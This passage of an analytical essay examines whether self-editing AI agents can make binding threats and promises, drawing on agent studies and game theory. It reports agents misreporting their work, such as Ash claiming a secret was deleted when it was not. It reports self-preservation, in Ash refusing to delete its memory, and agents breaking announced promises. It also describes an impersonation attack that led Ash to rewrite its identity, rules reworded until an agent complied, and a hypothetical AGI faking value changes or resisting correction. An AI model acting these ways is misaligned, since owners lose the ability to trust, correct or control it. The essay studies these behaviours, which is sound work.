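So an agent that wants to forget its true limit has to remove every copy and then start a new session. Its owner can reverse this by telling it the figure again. The seller could also tell it that the house is worth $20,000, although the agent would have less reason to trust him.

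### Editing the rules and the goal

The agent could instead leave its notes alone and add the line "Never offer more than $16,000" to AGENTS.md. OpenClaw's developers recommend that file for operating rules and SOUL.md for voice and stance. They expect agents to edit themselves, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends by telling the agent that the file "is yours to evolve". The template also asks the agent to inform the user of any change, but the agent can edit that request too.

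The rule gives the model a reason to refuse $18,000 but does not prevent it from accepting. The model receives the rule along with the rest of the context, including whatever the seller has just said, and its weights determine how it responds. OpenClaw's documentation on memory warns that a note can preserve a requirement for approval but "does not enforce policy". For hard limits, it recommends approval settings, sandboxing (which confines an agent to certain parts of a computer) and scheduled tasks. A payment tool that rejected any sum over $16,000 would stop the purchase whatever the model wrote, unless the agent could also change the tool.

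Other people can change an agent's rules too. One of the researchers who tested Ash renamed his chat account "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of the mismatch, and Ash accepted him as its owner. On his instructions, it overwrote its memory, its tool settings and its description of its own character, and renamed itself Amber. The dashboard shows two rewrites of the memory file, ten minutes apart, both made under his control. The agent became Ash again only in a later recovery session.

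A seller might get an agent like Ash to drop its commitment just by pretending to be its owner, whereas Schelling's seller had to pay a third party to release the buyer from his bet.

Changing the objective could have wider effects than adding a rule. Suppose the agent's files tell it to get the best deal it can on a house worth $20,000, and it changes this to "treat spending more than $16,000 on this house as worse than not buying it". If the seller then offers the house for $16,000 but asks for another $3,000 for the curtains, the new objective gives the agent a reason to refuse, while a rule against offering more than $16,000 for the house would not clearly cover the curtains.

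The stated objective is still only text, and tendencies the model acquired in training can work against it. The agent's owner also does not control everything else that affects its behavior. When researchers asked the agent Quinn about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its replies broke off with "An unknown error occurred". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot AI, which hosts the model. Neither Quinn nor its owner could have prevented the errors by editing a workspace file.

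*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) uses a stricter definition of self-modification, in which an agent can alter the parts that govern its own future learning and decisions. Such an agent might change any of five things: which ideas it can represent, how it learns from new evidence, which changes to itself it accepts, what it remembers, or what it treats as reward. An OpenClaw agent that edits its files mostly changes what it remembers and what its instructions describe as success. It still learns from new evidence in the same way, because that depends on the model.

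### Changing the weights

To change the weights, someone trains the model further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. The house-buying agent could collect a thousand negotiations in which the buyer walks away at $16,001 and fine-tune its model on them. If this worked, the model would tend to walk away even if its files were empty, and editing a note would not remove that tendency.

None of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could do this. Anthropic does not release the weights of Claude Opus 4.6, and although Moonshot AI releases those of Kimi K2.5, the agents used the model through Moonshot's own service.

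Some models have taken part in their own retraining. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-7B write study notes on short passages. A program fine-tuned the model on those notes, then tested it on the passages without showing them. After training on the passages alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Once the researchers had rewarded it for writing notes that improved its results, it answered 47.0% correctly after training on its notes. However, it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones. The model controlled only the content of its notes, because the researchers chose the method, the reward and the test. The training taught it facts from short passages, which is very different from a model deciding to become more stubborn.

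A fine-tuned model is easy to restore if someone has kept a copy of the old weights, but correcting it by further training may be harder. Wang and colleagues imagine a learner that responds to both success at its task and human correction, and that gradually gives less weight to correction. It still performs well and appears to accept feedback, but the same amount of feedback changes it less and less. Their argument is mostly theoretical, supported by a small simulation, and they do not claim to have observed this in a deployed system.

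### Rules that agents announced for themselves

Agents sometimes say that they have changed how they will behave. In one case Natalie Shapira separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests in a shared channel, Doug wrote that the request looked like social engineering, meaning an attempt to trick them into revealing how their systems worked. Mira agreed and announced a rule: "I'll stop complying with filesystem requests from her."

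The researchers could not find the rule in Mira's memory files. They do not report whether Mira followed it, only that it is unclear whether the agent would have done so later. The announcement could have influenced Mira's replies while the conversation remained in its context, but it might have been lost in a new session. The group that ran these agents seems to have learned this from experience. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes them as writing down hard rules because "understanding a principle doesn't guarantee following it".

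During the dispute over the published names, Alex told Ash to leave the chat server, and Ash agreed. It then wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but replied again each time someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could not block incoming messages or stop its own processing. Saving "I'm done responding" as a rule in a file might have shortened its replies, but the scaffold would still have run the model whenever a message arrived.

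Ash could not leave by itself either, because only an administrator could remove it. After it had spent over an hour promising to leave, its owner told it that the server belonged to Ash and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash answered, "Understood. I'll stay." If its promise to leave had been a threat, one message from its owner would have cancelled it.

Ash was more stubborn about its memory. Alex offered to forgive it if it deleted MEMORY.md entirely. Ash had earlier offered to delete the file, but now it refused, saying that it would cease to exist as a coherent agent. It kept refusing when several people pressed it, and even when another agent argued that losing one's memory is not death. Ash also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however the researcher reframed the request, and Jarvis consistently refused to alter stored emails directly. These refusals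 may come more from the models' training than from anything in their files, though the study was not designed to separate the two.

Written rules did influence the agents. A researcher named Negev persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but Negev could still edit the document. He added special days when Ash was to behave unusually, including a "security test day" when it should try to get other agents to shut themselves down. When he reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. He then reworded the instructions, sometimes in response to what Ash had said when it refused, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

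Negev's experiment shows that a rule in a file can lead an agent to do things it would otherwise be unlikely to do, such as sending Flux manipulative emails. It also shows that the agent's behavior depends heavily on wording. A house-buying agent with a $16,000 limit in its instructions might refuse one seller's request to exceed it but agree when another seller words the request better.

The agents' reports about their own actions were unreliable too. Shapira had asked Ash to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It then reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner found the message still there on the email provider's website. Ash had wiped only its local email software. An agent that reports having deleted its own escape route could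 be mistaken in the same way.

In another test, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file. Ash started two background programs that ran in endless loops, said the setup was complete, and moved on. The programs needed no further decisions from the model, and they would have kept running until someone stopped them, whatever Ash wrote next. They were more like the automatic machines in the deterrence literature than any of Ash's promises were.

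### Promises with nothing behind them

Ash promised to stop responding but had no way to keep that promise. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises of this kind more systematically. They use "commitment" to mean the promise itself, not a change that binds the speaker.

By their definition, a promise is feasible if something in the agent's tools or runtime could carry out the promised act at the right time, and empty otherwise. A chatbot that runs only when you write to it makes an empty promise if it says it will remind you tomorrow. A promise to send an email is also empty if the chatbot has no access to email, as is a promise that a colleague will call if the chatbot has no way to instruct that colleague.

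A feasible promise is anchored if the agent also calls a suitable tool in the same turn, for instance to schedule a reminder. If the agent has a scheduler but only says "I'll remind you", the promise is feasible but unanchored, and no reminder will arrive on the day.

Suppose the house-buying agent tells the seller, "If I haven't heard from you by Friday, I'll withdraw my offer." If the agent runs only when someone writes to it, the threat is empty. A scheduler makes the threat feasible, and the threat becomes anchored once the agent schedules the withdrawal for Friday. The agent could still cancel the scheduled job on Thursday, so an anchored threat need not be binding.

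Tang and colleagues tested this with 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay rent or to report when software tests had finished. They built five versions of an assistant. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In half the trials, they also told the model what it could do after the conversation ended.

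With no tools and no information about their situation, four fairly small open-weight models (Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B) failed in 45.9% of their responses by making an empty promise, making an unanchored one or falsely claiming to have done something already. GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model tested separately, failed in 4.4%. Its rate was lower mostly because it declined requests or asked questions instead of promising. It was not especially good at using its tools, and all five models sometimes made feasible promises without taking the step that would have made them real.

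Telling the smaller models what they could and couldn't do nearly halved their failures when no tool would have helped, because they made fewer impossible promises. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, as they were no more likely to act on promises they could have kept. Adding explicit instructions to use the right tool or decline removed most failures, but the models also refused more often to do things they could have done. Having a separate program check each reply and send back the bad ones worked better still, with fewer needless refusals.

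About half of the requests behind these rates came from templates that the researchers wrote, because they found almost no suitable requests in records of real chats. GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own. Comparison with human ratings showed that the checking system was more likely to flag a good reply than to miss a bad one. None of the requests involved a threat, and users had no reason to want the assistant to bluff.

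The test for anchoring is also lenient. Tang and colleagues checked only that the agent had called an appropriate tool, so a reminder for the wrong day would pass. Even a correct call may have no effect. In *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled jobs often failed to run until OpenClaw was upgraded on February 10.

### Goals that researchers install

The agents in *Agents of Chaos* edited their own files, usually because a person had asked them to. Researchers can measure more exactly whether an agent adopts a new goal when they install the goal themselves. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) did this in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, using a goal meant to make threats less harmful.

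In their example, Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he does. Bob has an AI agent that negotiates for him, and he gives it the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent is to care about this exactly as much as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn her money instead. She is as likely as before to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

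This works only if the goal actually makes the agent treat the two threats alike, and Alice can tell that it does. If the agent would give in to the threat of advertisements 40% of the time, it should also give in to the threat of money-burning 40% of the time. If Alice doesn't trust that it will, she will go on threatening the advertisements.

Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of producing this behavior.

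| Method | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Prompting | They explained the surrogate goal and told the model to adopt it |
| Fine-tuning | They trained the model to answer money-burning threats as it had answered ordinary ones |
| Three steps | They had the model detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and answer the translation, each in a separate context |
| Three steps with training | They did the same, but first fine-tuned the model to translate better |

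They tested these methods on 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a money-burning threat that would cost the threatener the same. Fine-tuning and one version of the three-step method were about equally good at making the model respond to the two threats in the same way. Both methods did far better than telling the model to adopt the goal.

Part of the reason may be that a model that is told why it has the goal can find grounds to ignore it. Oesterheld and colleagues worry that if the context explains surrogate goals, the model may reason that burning money hurts nobody and refuse to give in. People in Kavka's toxin puzzle have the same difficulty. The three-step method avoids this by leaving the explanation out of the final step, where the model choosing the answer is given only a threat to run advertisements. If the first two steps work perfectly, it has to treat both threats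 alike.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When it detects no money-burning threat, it leaves the original text unchanged, so the model responds as it normally would. Prompting and fine-tuning sometimes changed the model's behavior in unrelated situations, though this varied with the model and the test. For example, an agent might start trying to save other people's money when nobody had threatened anything.

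All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was already old when the results appeared. A newer model might follow a prompted goal more faithfully or be better at seeing through it. The researchers also designed and installed every version of the goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an agent would do with a goal it wrote itself.

### Beliefs that researchers implant, and what models report about themselves

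In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues gave language models false facts and tested how deeply the models believed them, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. A deeply believed fact should affect the model's answers to questions several steps removed from it. The model should still believe the fact when challenged or asked to check its own reasoning. Its internal activity for the fact should also resemble its activity for facts it learned normally.

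Stating the false fact in the prompt did not produce this kind of belief, and neither did small, targeted changes to the weights. Fine-tuning on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often did. Even then, if the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the model tended to abandon it when questioned, and the model's internal activity for that fact still differed from its activity for things it had learned normally.

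If this applies to the house-buying agent, a note saying that the house is worth $16,000 may produce only a shallow belief. The belief would affect the agent's opening offer, but the agent might abandon it when the seller pointed out what similar houses had sold for. Training on hundreds of surveys and valuations that agreed on $16,000 might produce a belief that could survive such an argument, but an agent that can edit only its files cannot train itself this way.

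An agent with altered weights has no file where it can look up what changed. Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models can describe such changes in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of choosing the riskier of two options, none of which described this tendency. When they asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold or risk-seeking. Another model, trained to write code with security flaws, reported that its code was insecure.

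So training can change both a model's disposition and its description of that disposition, even if the model was never trained to give the description. The match was imperfect. Betley and colleagues also trained models to behave differently when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Some could report that their behavior depended on something unusual, but they could not normally name the trigger when asked directly. A buyer trained in this way might accurately describe how it usually bargains but be unable to tell the seller what would make it walk away.

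## Whether self-rewriting erases the difference between claimed and real commitment

An agent that edits its own files might make a threat and commit to it with the same sentence. The house-buying agent can tell the seller "I will never pay more than $16,000" and save those words as a rule. If saving the rule is enough to bind the agent, it never needs to bluff, because it can make any threat true by writing it down.

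### An argument in four premises

The argument needs four premises.

1. The agent can write into itself the disposition to carry out its threat.
2. What it wrote will govern what it does when challenged.
3. Nobody will undo the change first.
4. The counterpart can tell that the other three are true.

If the first three conditions hold, the commitment is real, and a seller who holds out for $18,000 will lose the sale. Without the fourth, the commitment is real but not credible, like the threat posed by the Soviets' secret doomsday device.

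The third premise is about what people will do, not what they could do. Hammond and colleagues recall that in 2003 an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted it and did not. People may leave a change in place for similar reasons, even if they could easily undo it.

### Three views of what is left

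The idea that the difference disappears is most convincing for very simple programs. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes games, introduced by Tennenholtz in 2004, in which players commit to programs and read each other's before they play. Suppose the buyer's whole program is "accept any price up to $16,000, otherwise leave". The seller reads it, and the same program then bargains with him. The buyer's claim and its disposition are the same few lines of text. Kavka's toxin puzzle doesn't arise either, since the program needs no reason to leave.

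*Conditional Recall* also lists what can go wrong. For example, a player may modify its code after the inspection, or the code may be impossible to inspect fully. Each problem supports a different view of why claimed and real commitment still differ.

If the code can change after the inspection, the remaining question is whether the rewrite can be reversed. Rewriting does change what the agent would do, but only its disposition at the moment of the challenge counts, and an agent that became stubborn in ten seconds may stop being stubborn in another ten. The house buyer's bet was hard to undo because somebody else held the contract. On this view, the seller should ask who could change the agent before Friday and whether they would want to, because asking only whether the agent is committed is too vague.

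If the seller can't inspect the code, he has only the agent's word that it changed itself, however real and permanent the change. An agent that changed nothing could send the same message. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) shows how much this can hurt an honest party. In Li's example, a company offers an interest rate and an investor decides how much to lend. If the company doesn't repay, a court gives its assets to the investor. The more assets the company has, the less it is tempted to default, so its assets measure its commitment power.

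A weak company, with assets of 0.24, can credibly offer a rate of at most 20%. It borrows 0.2, repays 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 and gains 0.16. A strong company, with assets of 0.75 or more, can offer 50%, borrow 0.5 and gain 0.25. But if the investor can't see the assets, the weak company can also offer 50%, borrow 0.5 and default, which would gain it 0.76. Li proves that, under a standard restriction on what the investor may infer from a surprising offer, the strong company ends up offering 20% and gaining 0.16, even if almost all companies are strong.

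The result depends on strong companies being able to set themselves apart by borrowing at a slightly lower rate. An investor who was sure of repayment would accept that rate, and it saves money only for a company that means to repay. Defaulters therefore can't keep hiding among honest borrowers at a high rate. The simple threat game has no milder threat that only committed agents would make, so bluffers can hide there as long as enough other claimants are committed. Li also studies one-time promises, and notes that earlier papers on repeated dealings reached the opposite conclusion.

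### A machine that changes its values to be believed

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's. It cares only about how many paperclips exist, and its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realize this.

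The machine changes its utility function, which determines how much it values each outcome, to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. It then makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change. Years later, when it is strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

Miller and colleagues think a machine would usually make such a change only if it expects to do better by its old utility function, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function. The same method works for threats. If punishing Alice would leave the machine worse off, it could give itself a large penalty for breaking its word, and Alice would then have reason to believe the threat. Omohundro had suggested in 2008 that a machine might add a desire for revenge,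 even at a loss to itself, and reveal it to an opponent.

The machine would do even better if others wrongly believed it had changed for good. It might fake the change, or change sincerely after hiding a virus that will later restore its old values. In the story, the reformed machine searches itself for such a virus. It remembers being too stupid to plant one, but its earlier self could have falsified that memory. Other agents have the same worry, so they trust the change less, and the machine also has to spend resources on the search.

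Miller and colleagues also argue that the ability to rewrite oneself weakens reputation. A machine could cheat Alice in public and then visibly rewrite itself so that its next partner trusts it. In Myerson's pair of games, cheating gains a player 20 but then loses him 30. If a rewrite could restore his partner's trust and reduced his payoff by only 5, cheating would gain him 20 − 5 = 15.

This works only if the partner finds the rewrite convincing. If he doesn't, he will still judge the machine by its record. The machine's owner can't rewrite himself, so he still has a reputation to lose if people know which agents are his. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reputation depends on lasting identity, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name.

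Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that people could cast on themselves before a first date or a criminal trial to force themselves to tell the truth. Everyone would recognize its effect, so anyone who declined to cast it would look like a liar. Similarly, an agent that could bind itself but doesn't may look like a bluffer, even if it only wanted to stay flexible.

All this is a thought experiment, since today's agents can edit little more than a description of their goals.

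### Judging a change by the goals it replaces

It may seem odd for a machine to choose new goals that conflict with its present ones. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that can rewrite themselves.

A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it reset its utility function to give everything the top score. It does so, and then has no reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present goals but doesn't foresee that rewriting itself will change how it acts, so it may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present goals but foresees this change. It leaves the bug alone because a program that gives everything the top score would win fewer games.

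Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent will only modify itself in ways that leave its behavior just as good by its original goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar but narrower result. The proof by Everitt and colleagues seems at first to rule out the disposition to punish, because a challenged threatener would rather concede. This applies even if a challenge is unlikely, since the proof covers every possible response from the environment.

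However, the proof assumes that the world doesn't react to the agent's changes to itself, and deterrence depends on just such a reaction. Suppose first that the counterpart challenges with probability *c* whatever the agent has written. An agent that would concede gets

10(1 − *c*) + 4*c* = 10 − 6*c*,

and one that would punish gets 10 − 10*c*, which is less. Now suppose that rewriting itself lowers the chance of a challenge from *c* to *d*. The rewritten agent gets 10 − 10*d*, which is more than 10 − 6*c* whenever

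*d* < 0.6*c*.

So a realistic agent has reason to rewrite itself if this would cut the chance of a challenge by more than 40%.

Whether an agent that rewrites itself would later want to reverse the change depends on what it rewrote. If it changed its goals, it now prefers to punish, and it will protect the new goals for the same reason it protected the old ones. If it kept its goals and only added a rule, it will prefer to concede as soon as someone challenges it, and will drop the rule if it is free to reconsider. It may also want to drop the rule once the threat has worked, to avoid carrying a habit that could hurt it into its next negotiation.

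Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that someone else, such as the machine's creator, restores its old goals. But they warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly chosen goal. The owner may therefore be unable to correct the agent whose new goals are safest from reversal.

### Five agents that claim to be committed

Each of the following agents tells the seller that it has made itself unable to pay more than $16,000.

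| What the agent did | Would it walk away if it stayed as it is? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote "never concede", but may edit the line | If the model follows the line | The agent |
| Deleted its memory of bluffing | Probably not | Nobody needs to |
| Changed its weights | Probably, if the training worked | Anyone who can replace the model or shut it down |
| Changed itself but kept an unmodified copy | The changed version would | Whoever decides which version bargains |
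| Changed itself, but its owner can restore it | Yes | The owner |

When the seller asks for $18,000, the agent that wrote "never concede" can ignore the line or edit it. A second line forbidding edits would not help much, because the agent could edit that too. If edits take effect only in the next session, a seller who demands an immediate answer faces the old rule, but one who waits until tomorrow may face a more flexible buyer.

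The agent that deleted its memory of bluffing has made a self-deceived threat. It removed the note admitting that it would not walk away, but it kept its instructions and its estimate that the house is worth $20,000. It now says sincerely that it will leave. When the seller refuses, it works out that paying $18,000 would still gain $2,000, and it pays, because the deletion did not change its reasons for conceding.

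The agent with new weights comes closest to a real commitment, because it has no line of text left to edit. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a user can defeat such a commitment by shutting the agent down. How much that matters depends on the threat. If the agent threatened to walk away, shutting it down ends its bid just as walking away would, unless the owner sends someone else. If it threatened to act, for example by filing a lawsuit on Friday, shutting it down cancels the threat.

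The unmodified copy would gladly pay $18,000, so the commitment depends on which version decides. If the modified version decides, the copy poses little danger, because the modified version has no wish to bring it back. But a timer might start the copy, or the copy might be in charge and using the modified version as its spokesman. The seller would struggle to rule this out, since an agent can hardly prove that it has no other copy anywhere, so he would do better to find out which version can spend the money.

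An owner who can restore the agent has the same reason to do so as the original agent had to concede, since he is the one who gains $2,000. But he may not act in time. If the bargaining takes four seconds and he is asleep, the agent is as committed as it would be without an owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends requiring owners' approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value deal. It also recommends periods in which people can cancel such deals, though it notes that they could do this only at human speed.

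These precautions would protect an owner from his agent's mistakes, but would also weaken the agent's threats. Hammond and colleagues observe that commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to machines. The Soviet Union similarly built Perimeter, an automated system to guarantee a nuclear launch if Soviet leaders were incapacitated.

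### Who may release the agent

The owner can call off a threat his agent made for him. A promise is different because someone else is relying on it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether chat assistants recognize this. In each test, an assistant in a shared office channel promised one person that it would do something once a condition was met, such as book a room when the agenda was final. In most tests, someone then tried to cancel the promise.

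Under Wei and colleagues' rule, only Alice, someone she has named, or someone the operator's policy authorizes can release the assistant from its promise. Her manager can't do so merely by outranking her. Without a written policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise after a colleague's direct cancellation in 83% of runs, and Qwen3.8 27B did so in 89%, mostly without asking Alice. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B often made the opposite mistake, going ahead in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. In its transcripts, it acknowledges the cancellation and then books the room a few turns later.

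A paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise greatly reduced the larger models' mistakes, but the smaller models still acted on cancelled promises. Four of the five models tested with a ledger of their own promises stopped acting on cancelled ones.

Alice can release the assistant from its promise because the promise is for her benefit. A threat has no obvious equivalent of Alice, since its target would release the agent at once. If the house-buying agent treated its threat as a promise to the seller, he could cancel it by saying he didn't mind if the agent stayed. So the power to release the agent has to belong to its owner or to nobody.

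The errors that Wei and colleagues found would be more serious with threats than with room bookings. An agent that drops a commitment on anyone's word can't hold out against a seller who poses as the owner's colleague. An agent that loses track of cancellations might carry out a threat that its owner had called off.

### How many may go back on it

A counterpart who can't examine the agent has to rely on what similar agents have done. Suppose that 80% of the agents that claim to have rewritten themselves really did, and that 30% of those revert when someone challenges them. The other 20% are bluffing and would concede. The chance that a challenge meets with punishment is then

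0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

That is above one half, so the threat works. If 40% revert, the chance is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the threat fails. The chance is exactly one half when 37.5% revert.

| Share that revert when challenged | If 80% really rewrote themselves | If all did |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 55% | 0.36 | 0.45 |

How many people can revert before a threat stops working depends on what the counterpart stands to gain or lose. The seller of the house needs to be 75% sure that the buyer will walk away before he accepts $16,000. If 80% of buyers really rewrote themselves, he should hold out if more than 6.25% of those revert. A counterpart who would lose 54 from punishment and gain 6 from an unpunished challenge is deterred by a 10% chance of punishment. If 80% of the people threatening him really rewrote themselves, up to 87.5% of those could revert and the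 threat would still deter him.

These shares are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how often agents go back on threats. In tests by Wei and colleagues, models with no written policy dropped promises that nobody had cancelled in 8% to 64% of runs, depending on the model, which is a wide range around 37.5%. However, those promises were to do office errands, and some of the failures happened because one type of request left out text that the assistant needed.

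The share that revert may also rise by itself, much as self-deception could spread among the bluffing mothers. An agent that hides a way to revert loses almost nothing if its threat works and saves 4 points if the threat fails, so every agent that can hide one has a reason to. Once counterparts learn that more than 37.5% have done so, they all challenge. Miller and colleagues' machine, which searches itself for a virus, faces the same problem of detecting something hidden, but within itself.

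### Sincerity and follow-through

The counterpart could test the agent's sincerity, for example by questioning it or reading its private reasoning. At best, this would eliminate the bluffers. If 40% of agents revert, eliminating bluffers would raise the chance of punishment from 0.48 to 0.60, which is enough to deter. If 55% revert, the chance would still be only 0.45, because most agents would concede despite having passed the test honestly.

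Language models seem to break their word without any sign of insincerity. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine advanced models announce an action in simple games and then choose privately what to do. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios, and most of them did not state in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested three models over ten rounds and asked each for a private plan before its announcement. When a model broke its word, it had usually written the action it took in its plan, and in the most deceptive conditions it had done so more than 90% of the time. A model can write such a plan without remarking that the action would break a promise.

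But the plan shows only what the model intends to do before anyone responds. The house-buying agent may have no plan except to walk away, then make a new one when the seller refuses. The same model also ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deception across different games, so a good record in one kind of negotiation may be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

To test follow-through, someone has to challenge the agent and see what it does. The agent should have the same editing tools during the test as in the real negotiation, and its owner should have the same power to intervene. Otherwise the test may measure a commitment that nobody had a chance to undo.

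Hammond and colleagues mention that computer programs have an advantage over people because others can run the same code many times before dealing with it. The seller could repeatedly offer a copy of the agent the house at $18,000. An agent that gives in 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of refusing 300 times in a row. But the seller could also try different arguments on the copy in private until he finds one that makes it pay. Negev got Ash to comply in much the same way, by rewording his instructions. The agent's owner therefore has a good reason not to hand over a copy, even if his threat is real.

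### Evidence from outside the agent

A third party could hold the agent's files and old weights so that neither the agent nor its owner can restore them before an agreed date. This would support the premise that nobody will undo the change, but only weakly if the owner had kept a copy. It would not show that the model obeys what the agent wrote.

Remote attestation lets a computer prove which software it is running, so the seller could use it to confirm that the agent he is dealing with is the one he inspected. But knowing which weights are in use isn't enough to predict what the agent will do when he asks for $18,000.

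Inspection can also reveal too much. If the seller can read every file, he may find the note valuing the house at $20,000. Miller and colleagues suggest that machines could let a program read their code and disclose only their utility functions. That would still be a problem for this agent, because its utility function would show how much it values the house, which it wants to hide.

Outside enforcement of a commitment doesn't depend on what the agent has written. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside a sealed program called an Airlock, which both parties can check by remote attestation. Before taking any action the contract covers, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

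In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and permits the passport to be sent only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, then tries to send the passport to an address in a fraudulent email, and later claims the fee before the visa arrives. The Airlock stops all three without needing to determine the agent's motives. Once the consulate grants the visa, the Airlock releases the fee.

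The house buyer could put his money in an Airlock under a contract that forbids any payment above $16,000 until the end of the month. The seller would not need to care what the agent believes, what it has deleted or how many copies of it exist, because none of them could make a larger payment from that money. The agent would not need to rewrite itself either. This is similar to the board of directors limiting its agent's authority, except that a program enforces the limit.

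The owner might still ring the seller and offer another $2,000 from his savings, since an Airlock controls only what the parties put inside it. The parties also have to trust its software, its proof checker and its descriptions of what each tool does. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the design for only one agent under one contract.

A spending limit suits a threat to refuse, but an agent that threatens to punish needs a reason to follow through, which escrow can provide. If the threatener in the threat game deposits 5 with a third party and will lose it by conceding, conceding after a challenge is worth 4 − 5 = −1, and punishing becomes the better choice. Someone has to decide whether the threatener conceded. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that an automatic contract on a blockchain can't do this without a reliable digital source of information about what happened.

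As with the house buyer's bet, the parties may also pay whoever holds the escrow to cancel it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would hold a user to a set of rules for a fixed time, during which even the user could not revoke them. The device could prove to other parties that the user had made the commitment. Users could renew the commitment before it expired, so the others would have some warning if someone failed to renew.

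In Li's model, public information about commitment power helps only if it rules out the weakest type that a borrower might be, because each borrower gets the terms of the weakest company in its rating band. This suggests, by analogy, that a certificate showing an agent passed a sincerity interview might add little if an agent that can edit its own rules can earn the same certificate. A certificate that excludes every agent that its owner can restore within the hour would be more informative to the seller.
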